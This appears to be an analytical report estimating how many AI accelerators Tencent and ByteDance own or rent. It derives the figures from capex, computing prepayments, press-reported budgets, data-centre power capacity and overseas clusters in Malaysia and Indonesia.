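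The quarterly gaps between Tencent's booked and paid spending mostly cancel out over time. Tencent paid 54% more than it booked in the third quarter of 2025 and 20% less a year later, but the totals for all five quarters differ by only 3%. For a single quarter, booked spending is the better guide to deliveries because it includes servers without waiting for payment to fall due. Over a year or more, it matters little which figure an analyst uses.

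### The prepayments are separate from capex

Free cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in, minus what it spends on capital assets and, in Tencent's case, on media content and leases. Tencent reported free cash flow of minus 69.1 billion yuan for the third quarter of 2026. Without prepayments for computing, it would have been plus 16.9 billion, according to 韦 (2026), in *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流*. The difference implies prepayments of 86.0 billion, which matches the calculation in 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026). For the second quarter, Tencent gave equivalent figures of minus 13.8 billion and plus 37.6 billion, which imply prepayments of 51.4 billion.

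Here is how the cash flows fit together, in billions of yuan.

| | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations before computing prepayments | 104.1 | 88.6 |
| Prepayments for computing | −51.4 | −86.0 |
| Capex payments | −59.3 | −65.1 |
| Media content | −5.0 | −4.6 |
| Lease payments | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−13.8** | **−69.1** |

Tencent includes the prepayments in operating cash flow, so they come on top of its capex payments. NextFin News, cited earlier, is therefore wrong that prepayments made up 87% of the second quarter's capex payments. It divided the 51.4 billion in prepayments by the 59.3 billion in capex payments as if one were part of the other. The third-quarter figures also show that they are separate, because the prepayments (86.0 billion) exceeded both the capex payments (65.1 billion) and the capex Tencent booked (81.4 billion).

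Press reports of Tencent's November earnings call also blur this distinction. For example, *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (郑, 2026) treats "cash capex" and prepayments as the same thing. In Tencent's accounts they are separate outflows that totalled 151.1 billion yuan in the third quarter.

### Owned equipment or rented capacity

Tencent's second-quarter announcement describes the money as "prepayments for compute procurement" that will provide infrastructure for its AI models, apps and cloud customers. It does not state who will own that infrastructure, but most of the clues in the accounts suggest that the capacity is rented.

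Tencent recorded 137 billion yuan of prepayments over two quarters as operating cash flows, which is the strongest evidence that it was paying for services rather than buying its own servers. Under the international accounting standards it follows, a company normally records payments for its own long-lived equipment as investing cash flows and payments for services as operating cash flows.

Tencent's running costs are consistent with it renting outside computing. The cost of operating its technical infrastructure, excluding depreciation, doubled from 7.5 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2025 to 15.2 billion a year later. Depreciation, which reflects equipment and premises that Tencent owns or formally leases, rose by only 46%. The running costs probably include electricity and bandwidth too, but there is no obvious reason for these to grow twice as fast as the equipment that uses them.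 Dolphin Research, which publishes analysis for investors, also expected Tencent to rent outside computing because of the chip shortage.

Managers' comments about future prepayments are also consistent with rental. According to 郑, James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said that prepayments had been unusually high in the second and third quarters. He expected them to fall because Tencent had signed long-term contracts, and said they might even reverse in some quarters. Paying for computing in advance would produce such a reversal, because the customer later records the cost as it uses the service but pays no more cash.

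Two other balance-sheet items are inconclusive. Long-term prepayments and deposits rose from 24.5 billion to 91.2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, but that line could include multi-year service contracts as well as deposits on equipment. The value of the assets Tencent leases barely changed, at 17.7 billion yuan, but Tencent could still have signed large new leases, because a lease enters the accounts only when the equipment becomes available to the customer.

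The most reasonable treatment is to leave the prepayments out of Tencent's owned chips and list them separately. The choice makes a large difference to the estimate. If the whole 137 billion yuan were for AI equipment that Tencent will own, it would buy about 808,000 accelerators at 170,000 yuan each, compared with 538,000 from all the capex Tencent booked in the first nine months of 2026, at the central share and price. Future accounts should show whether the prepayments were for owned equipment, which would eventually appear in property, plant and equipment, or for rented computing, which would keep pushing up running costs.

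### One quarter's chips, counted five ways

With the central inputs of 55% and 170,000 yuan, each billion yuan of capex buys about 3,235 accelerators. For the third quarter of 2026, that gives 263,000 accelerators from the booked figure and 211,000 from the paid figure.

Delivery delays matter more. If chips arrive some time after Tencent pays for them, the number that arrived in the third quarter depends on what it paid earlier, when it was spending much less.

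| Basis for chips received in Q3 2026 | Billion yuan | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Booked in the quarter | 81.4 | 263,000 |
| Paid in the quarter | 65.1 | 211,000 |
| Paid one quarter earlier | 59.3 | 192,000 |
| Paid two quarters earlier | 37.0 | 120,000 |
| Paid four quarters earlier | 20.0 | 65,000 |

Differences in timing alone make the highest count four times the lowest, a wider spread than the full range of chip shares produces.

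Counting over several years narrows the spread. The next table covers only chips that Tencent has paid for since January 2024. It uses booked capex for 2024 and for the first and last quarters of 2025. The last column assumes that payments stay at 65.1 billion yuan a quarter until the end of 2027.

| Delivery after payment | Arrived in Q3 2026 | Arrived January 2024 to September 2026 | Arrived January 2024 to December 2027 |
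|---|---|---|---|
| Same quarter | 211,000 | 1.06 million | 2.11 million |
| One quarter | 192,000 | 850,000 | 1.90 million |
| Two quarters | 120,000 | 660,000 | 1.69 million |
| Four quarters | 65,000 | 480,000 | 1.27 million |
| **Top row divided by bottom row** | **3.3** | **2.2** | **1.7** |

Extending the count from one quarter to almost three years lowers the ratio from 3.3 to 2.2, which removes about half of the excess. The ratio falls more slowly after that. However long the period is, the delayed counts leave out chips still on order at the end of it, and there would be many of these because Tencent has spent so much recently. With a four-quarter delay, nearly 600,000 chips are missing in September 2026 and more than 800,000 at the end of 2027. This gap would shrink only after Tencent cut its spending.

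A one-quarter delay affects the count for the whole period more than the quarterly estimate. Tencent paid similar amounts in the second and third quarters of 2026, so the delay changes the quarterly estimate by only 10%. Over the whole period, it leaves out the latest quarter's 65.1 billion yuan, and the counts with and without the delay differ by 25%.

### Which delay is realistic

Depreciation roughly indicates when equipment starts work, because a company begins to depreciate a server when it is ready for use. Tencent reported 12.0 billion yuan of depreciation of property and equipment in its third-quarter announcement, up from 9.6 billion in the second quarter. That is an increase of 2.4 billion a quarter, or about 9.8 billion a year. If equipment lasts five years, which Dolphin Research treats as typical, Tencent had on average about 49 billion yuan more equipment in use than in the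 previous quarter.

That figure is best compared with half of the spending Tencent booked in one quarter plus half of what it booked in the next, because both depreciation figures are averages over a quarter.

| Delay between booking and use | Expected increase in equipment in use, billion yuan |
|---|---|
| None | 67 |
| One quarter | 42 |
| Two quarters | 26 |
| Four quarters | 16 |
| **Implied by depreciation** | **49** |

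The result falls between what no delay and a one-quarter delay would produce. Assuming the equipment lasts four or six years changes the result to 39 billion or 59 billion, still well above what a two-quarter delay would produce. Retirements of old servers would offset some of the new ones, which also suggests a short delay. Most of the equipment Tencent books therefore seems to be running within about three months, and the booked count of 263,000 is a reasonable estimate of what it received in the third quarter. The number it started using that quarter was probably lower, perhaps nearer the 171,000 implied by the second quarter's bookings.

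Some purchases, such as H200s, can still have longer delays. A buyer that paid Nvidia in advance in January 2026 could have waited two quarters or more. If Tencent has booked any H200s that are held up in Hong Kong, they could also inflate the latest estimate.

### How renting changes the picture

Rented accelerators add to the computing Tencent can use, but not to its holdings or its capex. Tencent records longer leases of specific equipment as leased assets, but its list of capex items does not include them. A single large prepayment for several years of rented computing can look like a purchase.

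Dolphin Research offers a way to put rent and capex on the same scale. After the first-quarter results, it assumed that Tencent would have 120 billion yuan of capex in 2026 and AI running costs of 36 billion a year. It multiplied the running costs by five, the usual life of the equipment in years, and added the capex:

**120 billion + 5 × 36 billion = 300 billion yuan**

Dolphin therefore considered Tencent's plans equivalent to about 300 billion yuan of spending by a competitor that bought everything and rented nothing. Tencent exceeded the assumed capex in nine months, but the method is still useful for comparing companies that rent different amounts.

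Rent is less useful for counting chips because it also covers the owner's electricity, buildings, staff, interest and profit. If 60% of it paid for AI equipment (an invented figure), the 180 billion yuan of rent over five years would represent 108 billion yuan of equipment, or about 635,000 accelerators at 170,000 yuan each. Capex of 120 billion yuan, with 55% spent on chips, would buy about 388,000. Tencent would then own fewer than 40% of the chips it could use, and a comparison based on capex alone would miss the rest.

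Tencent also rents out GPUs. Its president, Martin Lau, said that revenue from this business grew by more than 30% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, 智东西 reported. As with Alibaba's cloud, chips that Tencent owns and rents out count as its holdings, but chips that it rents and then sublets belong to neither Tencent nor its customer. An analyst who adds up the computing available to several Chinese companies can easily count such chips twice.

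Renting is also less secure than owning. Lau said in November that the latest restrictions had reduced the advanced computing Chinese companies could rent or build overseas, which might delay the release of Tencent's next model. Mitchell said Tencent was still adding capacity through domestic suppliers, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

### High prices and high payments through 2027

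Mitchell expects quarterly capex payments to fluctuate around their peak for the rest of 2026 and through 2027, then decline. If the peak is the third quarter's 65.1 billion yuan, Tencent will pay out about 325 billion in the five quarters to December 2027. Tencent would get 1.05 million accelerators from this spending at the central price, or about 940,000 at 190,000 yuan each, the all-in price of a Huawei Ascend 910C in September 2026.

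The higher price may be the better one to use, because Lau said equipment prices were high in 2026 and would stay high in 2027. He expected a large fall in 2028. Tencent is therefore planning its heaviest spending for the years when each yuan buys the fewest chips, presumably because it does not want to wait.

These are forecasts by managers with anxious shareholders, and Tencent has already missed its capex guidance once, in 2025, when chips were scarce. The company went from net cash of 58.2 billion yuan in June to net debt of 13.7 billion in September, so its managers had good reason to promise an end to the spending. Lower capex in 2028 won't necessarily mean fewer new chips if prices do fall. For example, if Tencent spent 20% less and prices dropped by 30%, it would buy 14% more accelerators than the year before.

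## ByteDance: estimates from press reports

ByteDance is probably the biggest spender of the three Chinese companies, but it is private and does not publish its capex. Every figure for its spending comes from analysts or from unnamed sources in press reports. Anyone converting these figures into chips first has to work out whether the money was spent or only planned, and whether articles that give the same figure rely on a single source.

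### The reported figures

The oldest figures in wide use are Zheshang Securities' from December 2024, summarised by Silicon UK. A year later the Financial Times reported ByteDance's plan for 2026, and EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026* gives the fullest account of that article. The same month, the South China Morning Post published a figure for ByteDance's Nvidia purchases, which Interactive Brokers repeated. In May 2026 ByteDance increased its plan, according to Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported a much larger sum 18 days later. The latest report, TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026), gives no new total.

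| Date | Origin | Kind of source | What it reported | Denial or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Zheshang Securities | Broker's estimate and forecast | 80 billion yuan in 2024; 160 billion in 2025, of which 90 billion for computing power | None known |
| January 2025 | Financial Times | Two unnamed people | More than $12 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 | ByteDance called it incorrect |
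| April 2025 | Caijing | Unnamed people | A stockpile of chips worth about 100 billion yuan | ByteDance called it untrue |
| December 2025 | Financial Times | Two unnamed people | 150 billion yuan spent in 2025; 160 billion planned for 2026, of which 85 billion for AI processors | Reuters could not immediately verify it |
| December 2025 | South China Morning Post | Unnamed people | About 85 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2025; 100 billion in 2026 | The 2026 figure depended on H200 sales |
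| 9 May 2026 | South China Morning Post | Two unnamed people | More than 200 billion yuan planned for 2026 | None known |
| 27 May 2026 | Bloomberg | Unnamed people | Up to $70 billion for 2026, more than double the 2025 figure | Still under discussion |
| December 2026 | Reuters | Unnamed people | Part of the 2027 Nvidia budget to go to Chinese chips, including ByteDance's own | Amounts not final |

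Only the figures for 2024 and 2025 describe spending, and the 80 billion yuan for 2024 is an outside estimate. For 2025, AESOP Academy (2026), repeating Bloomberg, gives roughly $25 billion, or about 180 billion yuan. That is about 20% more than the Financial Times' figure of 150 billion yuan, which covers AI infrastructure and may leave out other capex.

The reported figures for 2026 are all plans. The two reports from May can both be true, because "more than 200 billion" yuan is a minimum and "as much as $70 billion", or about 470 billion yuan, is a maximum. Feng describes a plan that ByteDance had already enlarged, while Bloomberg's sources describe a sum it was considering, so 200 billion yuan is the better working figure for 2026, though it could turn out far too low.

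### One source or several

The brokers, including Zheshang, were probably all repeating one earlier report, so their figures are not independent estimates. Zhitong Finance published the same 160 billion and 90 billion yuan that December and credited them to "media reports". 东吴证券 (2024), the brokerage Soochow Securities, took the 80 billion for 2024 from the online outlet AI范儿.

The Financial Times' January 2025 article may describe the same budget. It reported 40 billion yuan for chips bought in China and $6.8 billion for computing abroad. At the exchange rate at the time, these add up to 89.5 billion yuan, almost exactly the 90 billion that Zheshang assigned to computing power.

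If so, ByteDance's denial of the January article also makes Zheshang's 90 billion less certain. *ByteDance Denies TikTok Owner Plans to Invest USD12 Billion in AI Infrastructure* reports that a representative told the Chinese business newspaper Yicai that the reported budget plans were wrong. Inside Telecom's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Plans to Spend $12 bln on AI Chips* quotes a spokesperson who called the "anonymously sourced information about our plan" incorrect. Neither statement gave a correct figure or indicated whether the reported one was too high or too low. The denial is a reason to widen the range around 90 billion, but not to move it in either direction.

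The Financial Times' December 2025 report also spread widely. TrendForce's *ByteDance Reportedly to Boost 2026 AI Spend to $23B*, Business Recorder's *ByteDance plans to spend $23 billion towards AI infrastructure in 2026* (2025) and EqualOcean's account all repeat it, so they rest on one article with two sources. Such retellings can omit caveats. For example, SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025) begins by stating that ByteDance "has revealed" its plans, although ByteDance had announced nothing.

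The best support for the 160 billion yuan figure comes from Feng, whose two sources also described a preliminary plan of that size. This counts as confirmation unless the same two people spoke to both newspapers. Chen discloses that Alibaba, a competitor of ByteDance, owns the South China Morning Post. Nothing suggests that this ownership influenced the figures, but it makes a second newspaper's reporting more useful.

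Press reports and forecasts use the same figures for different things. Zheshang forecast 160 billion yuan for 2025, and the Financial Times reported 160 billion for 2026. The Financial Times gave 85 billion yuan for all AI processors in 2026, while the South China Morning Post gave the same figure for Nvidia chips in 2025. An analyst working from summaries can easily assign either figure to the wrong year, and a journalist may already have done so.

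Details in press reports are sometimes easier to check than totals. According to the Financial Times' sources, ByteDance planned a trial order of 20,000 H200s at around $20,000 each. Analytics Insight's *ByteDance Plans $14 Billion NVIDIA H200 Chip Purchase to Expand AI Capacity* put the price at $27,000. By November 2026, several large Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000 H200s. If ByteDance was one of them, it received about half of what it had planned to order, at a higher price. Even so, the sources may have described the plan accurately.

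### From a processor budget to chips

If a source gives the amount a company has set aside for AI processors, there is no need to guess the chip share. The 85 billion yuan ByteDance has set aside for AI processors in 2026 is 53% of its total capex of 160 billion yuan. At the all-in price of 170,000 yuan for an installed Huawei Ascend 910C, it would buy 500,000 accelerators. Applying a 55% chip share to total capex instead gives 518,000.

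The two results are close only because 53% is close to 55%. The processor budget is more useful for narrowing the range:

| Starting point | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of 160 billion yuan, chip share of 40%, 55% or 75% | 337,000 | 518,000 | 857,000 |
| Processor budget of 85 billion yuan | 447,000 | 500,000 | 607,000 |

Both rows use all-in prices of 190,000, 170,000 and 140,000 yuan. The highest result is 2.5 times the lowest when the chip share is unknown, but only 1.4 times when the processor budget is known.

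That improvement depends on what "AI processors" means. If the 85 billion yuan pays for bare cards at 90,000 yuan each, the price of a 910C at the start of 2026, ByteDance could buy 944,000 of them. Server and networking equipment costs about 80,000 yuan more per card, which adds 76 billion yuan. The total of 161 billion yuan is slightly more than the entire capex plan, so the budget cannot have been for bare cards at that price.

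The 85 billion yuan could have been for more expensive chips. At 189,000 yuan each, it would buy 450,000 H200 cards, and their servers and networking would bring the total to 121 billion yuan, or 76% of planned capex. That share is possible for a company that pays for few buildings, and the South China Morning Post's sources expected ByteDance to buy Nvidia chips on that scale if it could. But Chinese chips had to make up most of the mainland purchases in 2026, so 500,000 chips remains the better estimate for the original plan.

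Zheshang's 90 billion yuan for 2025 is more clearly defined. Futu reports that the other 70 billion yuan of forecast capex was for data-centre infrastructure and network equipment such as switches, so the 90 billion should cover servers but not the network between them. On that basis, an Nvidia H20 costs about 153,000 yuan, which gives 588,000 accelerators. Adding 18,000 yuan of networking per accelerator brings the total for AI equipment to about 101 billion yuan, or 63% of forecast capex instead of 56%.

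The next table converts total capex for each year, using the same three combinations of chip share and price as above.

| Year | Capex, billion yuan | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, estimate | 80 | 168,000 | 259,000 | 429,000 |
| 2025, reported spending | 150 | 316,000 | 485,000 | 804,000 |
| 2026, plan reported by Feng | 200 | 421,000 | 647,000 | 1.07 million |
| 2026, Bloomberg's maximum | 470 | 989,000 | 1.52 million | 2.52 million |

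The central estimate for 2024 is close to Omdia's figure of 230,000 Nvidia chips for ByteDance that year. The choice between the two press reports affects the 2026 estimate about as much as the choice of chip share and price.

The 25% increase Feng reported also overstates the growth in chips, because one of the two sources attributed it partly to rising memory prices. If 53% of the larger plan goes to processors and the all-in price rises from 170,000 to 190,000 yuan, ByteDance would get 559,000 accelerators, only 12% more than under the original plan.

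### What the budgets leave open

The reported budgets do not show which chips ByteDance buys. 鲍 reports in *字节跳动亮出算力底牌，自研CPU定档2027年量产，AI基础设施迎“自主可控”拐点* that the company planned to make at least 100,000 AI chips of its own design in 2026 and might raise that to 350,000. Dividing spending by a market price would undercount these chips, as it would Alibaba's Zhenwu chips. Adding 350,000 cheap chips would make a large difference to a central estimate of 500,000 to 650,000 accelerators for the year.

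*ByteDance Seeks to Buy More Chinese AI Chips to Fuel Computing Power*, by Lv and Chen, reported that in June 2026 ByteDance was also negotiating a smaller order of 50,000 chips from Iluvatar CoreX, some for training and some for inference. AESOP Academy mentions a possible purchase of millions of chips from the US company Qualcomm to run AI agents. If the Qualcomm chips are much weaker than data-centre accelerators, including them would make the chip count nearly meaningless.

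ByteDance may also have sold some of the chips it bought. Caijing reported that Tencent paid ByteDance about 2 billion yuan for GPUs, mainly H20s, in the first quarter of 2025, and that Alibaba bought some too. ByteDance denied the report. At $11,400 a card, Tencent's purchase would be about 24,000 chips. An analyst who converts both companies' capex into chips would count these twice, but they would be only about 5% of the central estimate for 2025.

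The budgets cover ByteDance's operations worldwide, so the number of chips in mainland China is lower than these totals.

### A fifth of China's data-centre capacity

SemiAnalysis looked at the data centres ByteDance uses instead of its spending. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes a model that tracks the construction and, where possible, the tenants of more than 1,000 data centres belonging to over 60 operators in China. Those already delivered total more than 24 gigawatts (GW) of capacity. ByteDance occupies roughly a fifth of this, or about 4.8 GW, and rents nearly all of it.

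Published estimates of the national total differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, in *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, an analysis by the energy consultancy Rystad, count 32 GW at the end of 2025 and expect 40 GW a year later. Estimating ByteDance's capacity as a fifth of Rystad's larger total would be wrong, because SemiAnalysis built its 4.8 GW estimate for ByteDance from individual buildings. If SemiAnalysis missed data centres that other companies use, ByteDance's share would fall but the 4.8 GW would not change.

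Renting on this scale should raise the share of ByteDance's capital expenditure that goes to chips, as leasing does for Oracle. The developer of Galaxy, a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, is building all four phases to order for two internet companies, according to *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026).

Even when ByteDance builds its own data centers, construction is a small part of the cost. Data Center Dynamics reports that it will invest $614 million in a campus in Datong with 12,604 server cabinets of 12 kilowatts (kW) each, or about 151 megawatts (MW). If an installed 910C needs about 1.4 kW, a figure derived below, the campus could power around 109,000 of them. They would cost 18.6 billion yuan, compared with about 4.4 billion for the campus, so AI equipment would make up 81% of the total.

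ByteDance's chip share should therefore be near the top of the 40–75% range, but it is only 53% to 63% in the reported budgets. Much of the difference is probably spending on ordinary servers, which ByteDance needs to store and deliver an enormous amount of video. The 85 billion yuan may also cover only the chips, with the servers that house them counted elsewhere in the budget. Raising the share from 55% to 65% would increase the central estimate for 2025 from 485,000 accelerators to 574,000.

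### Counting chips from electricity

A second method, which does not depend on press reports of spending, estimates chip holdings from electrical capacity and the power each accelerator needs, including its share of the server and network. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) provides such an estimate for a campus of the Chinese data-centre landlord VNET. It uses satellite images and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that the campus has 221 MW for computing equipment and holds Ascend 910Cs equivalent to 123,000 H100s. It lists ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips but marks both as speculative.

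At 0.77 H100e per chip, 123,000 H100e is about 160,000 chips:

**221 MW ÷ 160,000 = about 1.4 kW per accelerator**

ByteDance also needs power for servers that do not run AI. Rystad estimates that AI and other high-performance computing account for 39% of China's data-centre capacity in 2026. Applying that share to ByteDance gives:

**4.8 GW × 39% = 1.87 GW for AI**

**1.87 GW ÷ 1.4 kW = about 1.35 million accelerators** (using the unrounded 1.38 kW)

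The estimate needs no further deduction for the ordinary processors inside AI servers, because the 1.4 kW per accelerator already includes them and storage. That figure is all of the campus's computing power divided by the number of accelerators. In a 400 MW data centre, about 312 MW reaches the GPUs and 48 MW goes to ordinary processors and storage, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*.

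Each row of the next table changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| 39% of capacity for AI, all of it in use | 1.35 million |
| 25% of capacity for AI | 870,000 |
| 65% of capacity for AI | 2.26 million |
| Only 70% of the AI capacity filled with servers | 950,000 |
| The 4.8 GW includes cooling and other overheads of 10% | 1.22 million |

The estimate depends most on the AI share. ByteDance's video services could push its share below the national average, while its chatbot Doubao, with 345 million monthly users, could push it above. Rystad's percentage also may not apply to SemiAnalysis's capacity figure, because their totals differ. Rystad's 39% of 40 GW is 15.6 GW of AI capacity. If SemiAnalysis's 24 GW includes all of that capacity and omits only non-AI sites, AI would make up 65% of the total.

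The count would be lower if some of the space were empty. A landlord can hand over a building months before the tenant has chips to install, and chips were scarce in China in 2025 and 2026.

To compare this with capex, suppose ByteDance spent 80 billion yuan in 2024, 150 billion in 2025 and three-quarters of a 200 billion plan by September 2026. The total of 380 billion would buy 1.23 million accelerators at a chip share of 55%, or 1.68 million at 75%. The electricity estimate falls between these figures. But the capex figure covers the whole world and the electricity figure only mainland China, so they agree less closely than they seem to. ByteDance's mainland data centres probably have some empty space, or use less of their power for AI than the national average.

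The estimate is much less reliable for computing power than for the number of chips. If all 1.35 million accelerators were 910Cs, they would provide 1.04 million H100e. ChinaTalk estimated from demand that the whole country needs at least 558,000 H100e, about 431,000 to serve users and 128,000 to train models. ByteDance alone could own nearly twice that minimum, but it is more likely that many of its chips are slower than the 910C. If all 1.35 million were as slow as the H20, they would provide only about 200,000 H100e.

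Epoch AI's cost estimate for the VNET campus is not a good basis for converting ByteDance's gigawatts into a cost. The $8.4 billion estimate includes the buildings and comes to about 368,000 yuan per chip, more than twice the all-in price of a 910C. It is also about $38 million per megawatt, the same rate as Epoch AI's projection for the finished campus. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the first phase at Galaxy cost a fifth of what it would have in the United States.

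### Whether ByteDance can afford it

ByteDance earned roughly $50 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg's sources, about twice its reported capex for that year. The Information reported in *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* that net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion in the first half of 2026, although revenue grew by around 30%. At that pace, ByteDance would earn $40 billion in the full year, enough to cover Feng's 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) but well short of $70 billion.

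The fall in profit is weak evidence of how much ByteDance spent, because a company deducts the cost of equipment from profit gradually. If ByteDance buys servers evenly through the year and writes them off over five years, spending $70 billion in 2026 instead of $30 billion would reduce first-half profit by only about $1 billion, or 5%. Rent, electricity or salaries could easily account for a change of that size.

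A large loan would make the higher figure easier to pay for. In September 2026 ByteDance was preparing to borrow $29.6 billion from a group of banks, up from a planned $20 billion, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). Added to $40 billion of profit, this comes to almost exactly $70 billion, but the match may be a coincidence. The loan was for general corporate purposes, and the parties had not yet signed it. ByteDance also had about $50 billion in cash at the end of 2024, Silicon UK reported, so it may not need to borrow to spend that much. Its finances do not rule out any of the reported plans, and chip supply is more likely to limit what it can buy.

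## Chips bought or rented outside China

ByteDance's reported budgets cover its operations worldwide, and many of the chips it uses abroad belong to other companies. An analyst therefore has to determine both where each chip is and who owns it. If a ByteDance subsidiary owns chips in Malaysia, they belong in the company's holdings but not in a count of chips in China. If Oracle owns chips there and rents them to ByteDance, they belong in Oracle's holdings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) introduces a dataset of the computing power that leading AI developers use, which Epoch AI keeps separate from its data on what companies own.

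### Four arrangements and where the money appears

| Arrangement | Capex | Operating costs | Lease liabilities | Whose holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned in China | Yes | Depreciation, power, upkeep | No | The company's |
| Chips owned abroad by a subsidiary | Yes, in the group's accounts | Depreciation, power, upkeep | No | The company's, but outside its mainland count |
| Chips leased abroad under a dedicated contract | Usually no | Rent, or depreciation of the leased asset | Yes, if the contract counts as a lease | The supplier's |
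| Chips rented by the hour | No | Rent | No | The supplier's |

Dedicated contracts are hard to classify. Under international accounting standards, a contract is a lease if it covers specific equipment and the customer controls how that equipment is used. The customer then records an asset and a matching liability for future rent. If the supplier can freely swap the machines or decides how to run them, the contract is a service, and the rent is an ordinary running cost. Two companies with nearly identical clusters can therefore report them differently. Some companies also include certain leases in their published capex, as in the 2025 total for the big US cloud companies, so the definition of capex needs checking each time.

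A company can also lease a building and fill it with its own chips. The lease liability then covers the building, and the chips are in capex as usual.

US law has limited how many advanced chips Chinese companies can own abroad. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send such chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In May 2025 the Commerce Department stopped enforcing a later rule, which left doubt about whether the 2023 requirement still applied. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that it did. It is unclear how many chips the subsidiaries received in the intervening year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using those chips.

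### ByteDance and Oracle in Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, is the centre of ByteDance's computing abroad. In *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, written for SemiAnalysis, Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) wrote that ByteDance was Oracle's largest GPU customer. They expected the two companies' largest joint cluster to reach 600–700 MW within a year and possibly 2 GW by 2028. A forecast based partly on SemiAnalysis's work put the cluster at about 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. At 2.5 H100e per B300, that is 625,000 H100e.

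Power capacity provides a rough check on that figure. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) describes a Johor campus where four buildings that opened by October 2026 added 233 MW and 302,000 H100e. At the same H100e per megawatt, 600–700 MW would support between 310,000 and 360,000 B300s. The forecast of 250,000 is lower, but reasonable if some of the power goes to cooling or ordinary servers, or if the cluster grew more slowly than SemiAnalysis expected.

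The whole Nusajaya campus has an estimated 584,000 H100e, and Epoch AI lists the chips' owner as unknown. ByteDance was the largest customer of the campus's landlord, DayOne, in 2025, and Oracle was the second largest, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. The campus may be part of the joint cluster, so adding the two figures could count the same chips twice.

Oracle or another cloud company probably owns most of these chips. The campus cost about $17.9 billion including its buildings, or 125 billion yuan at 7 yuan to the dollar. That would be a third of ByteDance's estimated worldwide spending from 2024 to September 2026. But ByteDance could own part of the campus, because some of the buildings opened during the year when the licence requirement was in doubt.

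Ownership is clearer at a smaller site in Indonesia. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) names Oracle as the owner and estimates that the site has B200s and B300s totalling 84,000 H100e. ByteDance may rent the whole site, since it is widely believed to have most of Oracle's GPU capacity in South-East Asia, but renting it would not add to ByteDance's own holdings.

### The Aolani Cloud arrangement

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian company, to install about 500 Nvidia systems in Malaysia. The systems would contain about 36,000 B200 chips and could cost more than $2.5 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). Aolani would buy them from Aivres, a server maker.

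Aolani would formally own and operate the cluster, according to *WSJ*, Particle.news' summary of the report. The chips would therefore count as Aolani's holdings, even if only ByteDance used them. Aolani then had only about $100 million of hardware, one twenty-fifth of the planned purchase, so it probably needed outside funding. Initial payments had reportedly been made, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. If ByteDance supplied the funding, it may have paid much of the cost of chips that Aolani would own.

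The reported cost comes to about $69,000 per chip, well above the usual $50,000 or less for such systems with networking. Storage, other equipment or Aivres's margin might explain the difference.

### What the rented chips do to ByteDance's total

In the previous section's central estimate, ByteDance's capex from 2024 to September 2026 would buy 1.23 million accelerators. The next table adds the rented clusters. It assumes an average of 0.46 H100e per purchased chip, as in the central case for Alibaba, because ByteDance's chip mix, like Alibaba's, is unknown.

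| What the count includes | Accelerators | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought with capex | 1.23 million | 570,000 |
| Those plus Aolani | 1.27 million | 660,000 |
| Those plus Aolani and the Oracle cluster | 1.52 million | 1.28 million |

Including both clusters raises the number of chips by 23% but more than doubles the computing power. The top row is the estimate of what ByteDance has bought, and the bottom row is closer to what it can use, assuming both clusters are complete and ByteDance rents all their chips. A single published total for "ByteDance's chips" could refer to either figure.

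The top row may include some rented chips, because press reports of "AI infrastructure" spending don't always separate purchases from rent. If ByteDance's reported budgets include payments to Oracle, dividing those budgets by the price of a chip treats rent as purchases, and adding the Oracle cluster then counts the same computing capacity twice.

The Financial Times' January 2025 figures imply that 45% of ByteDance's spending was for China, with $6.8 billion (about 49.5 billion yuan) going to computing abroad. ByteDance called the figures incorrect.

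Applying 45% to all three years would reduce the estimate of accelerators bought in mainland China from 1.23 million to about 550,000. That looks too low, because ByteDance's electrical capacity in China suggests about 1.35 million, or 870,000 if AI uses only a quarter of that power. The 45% also comes from a disputed plan for a single year, which is too little evidence for dividing three years of spending.

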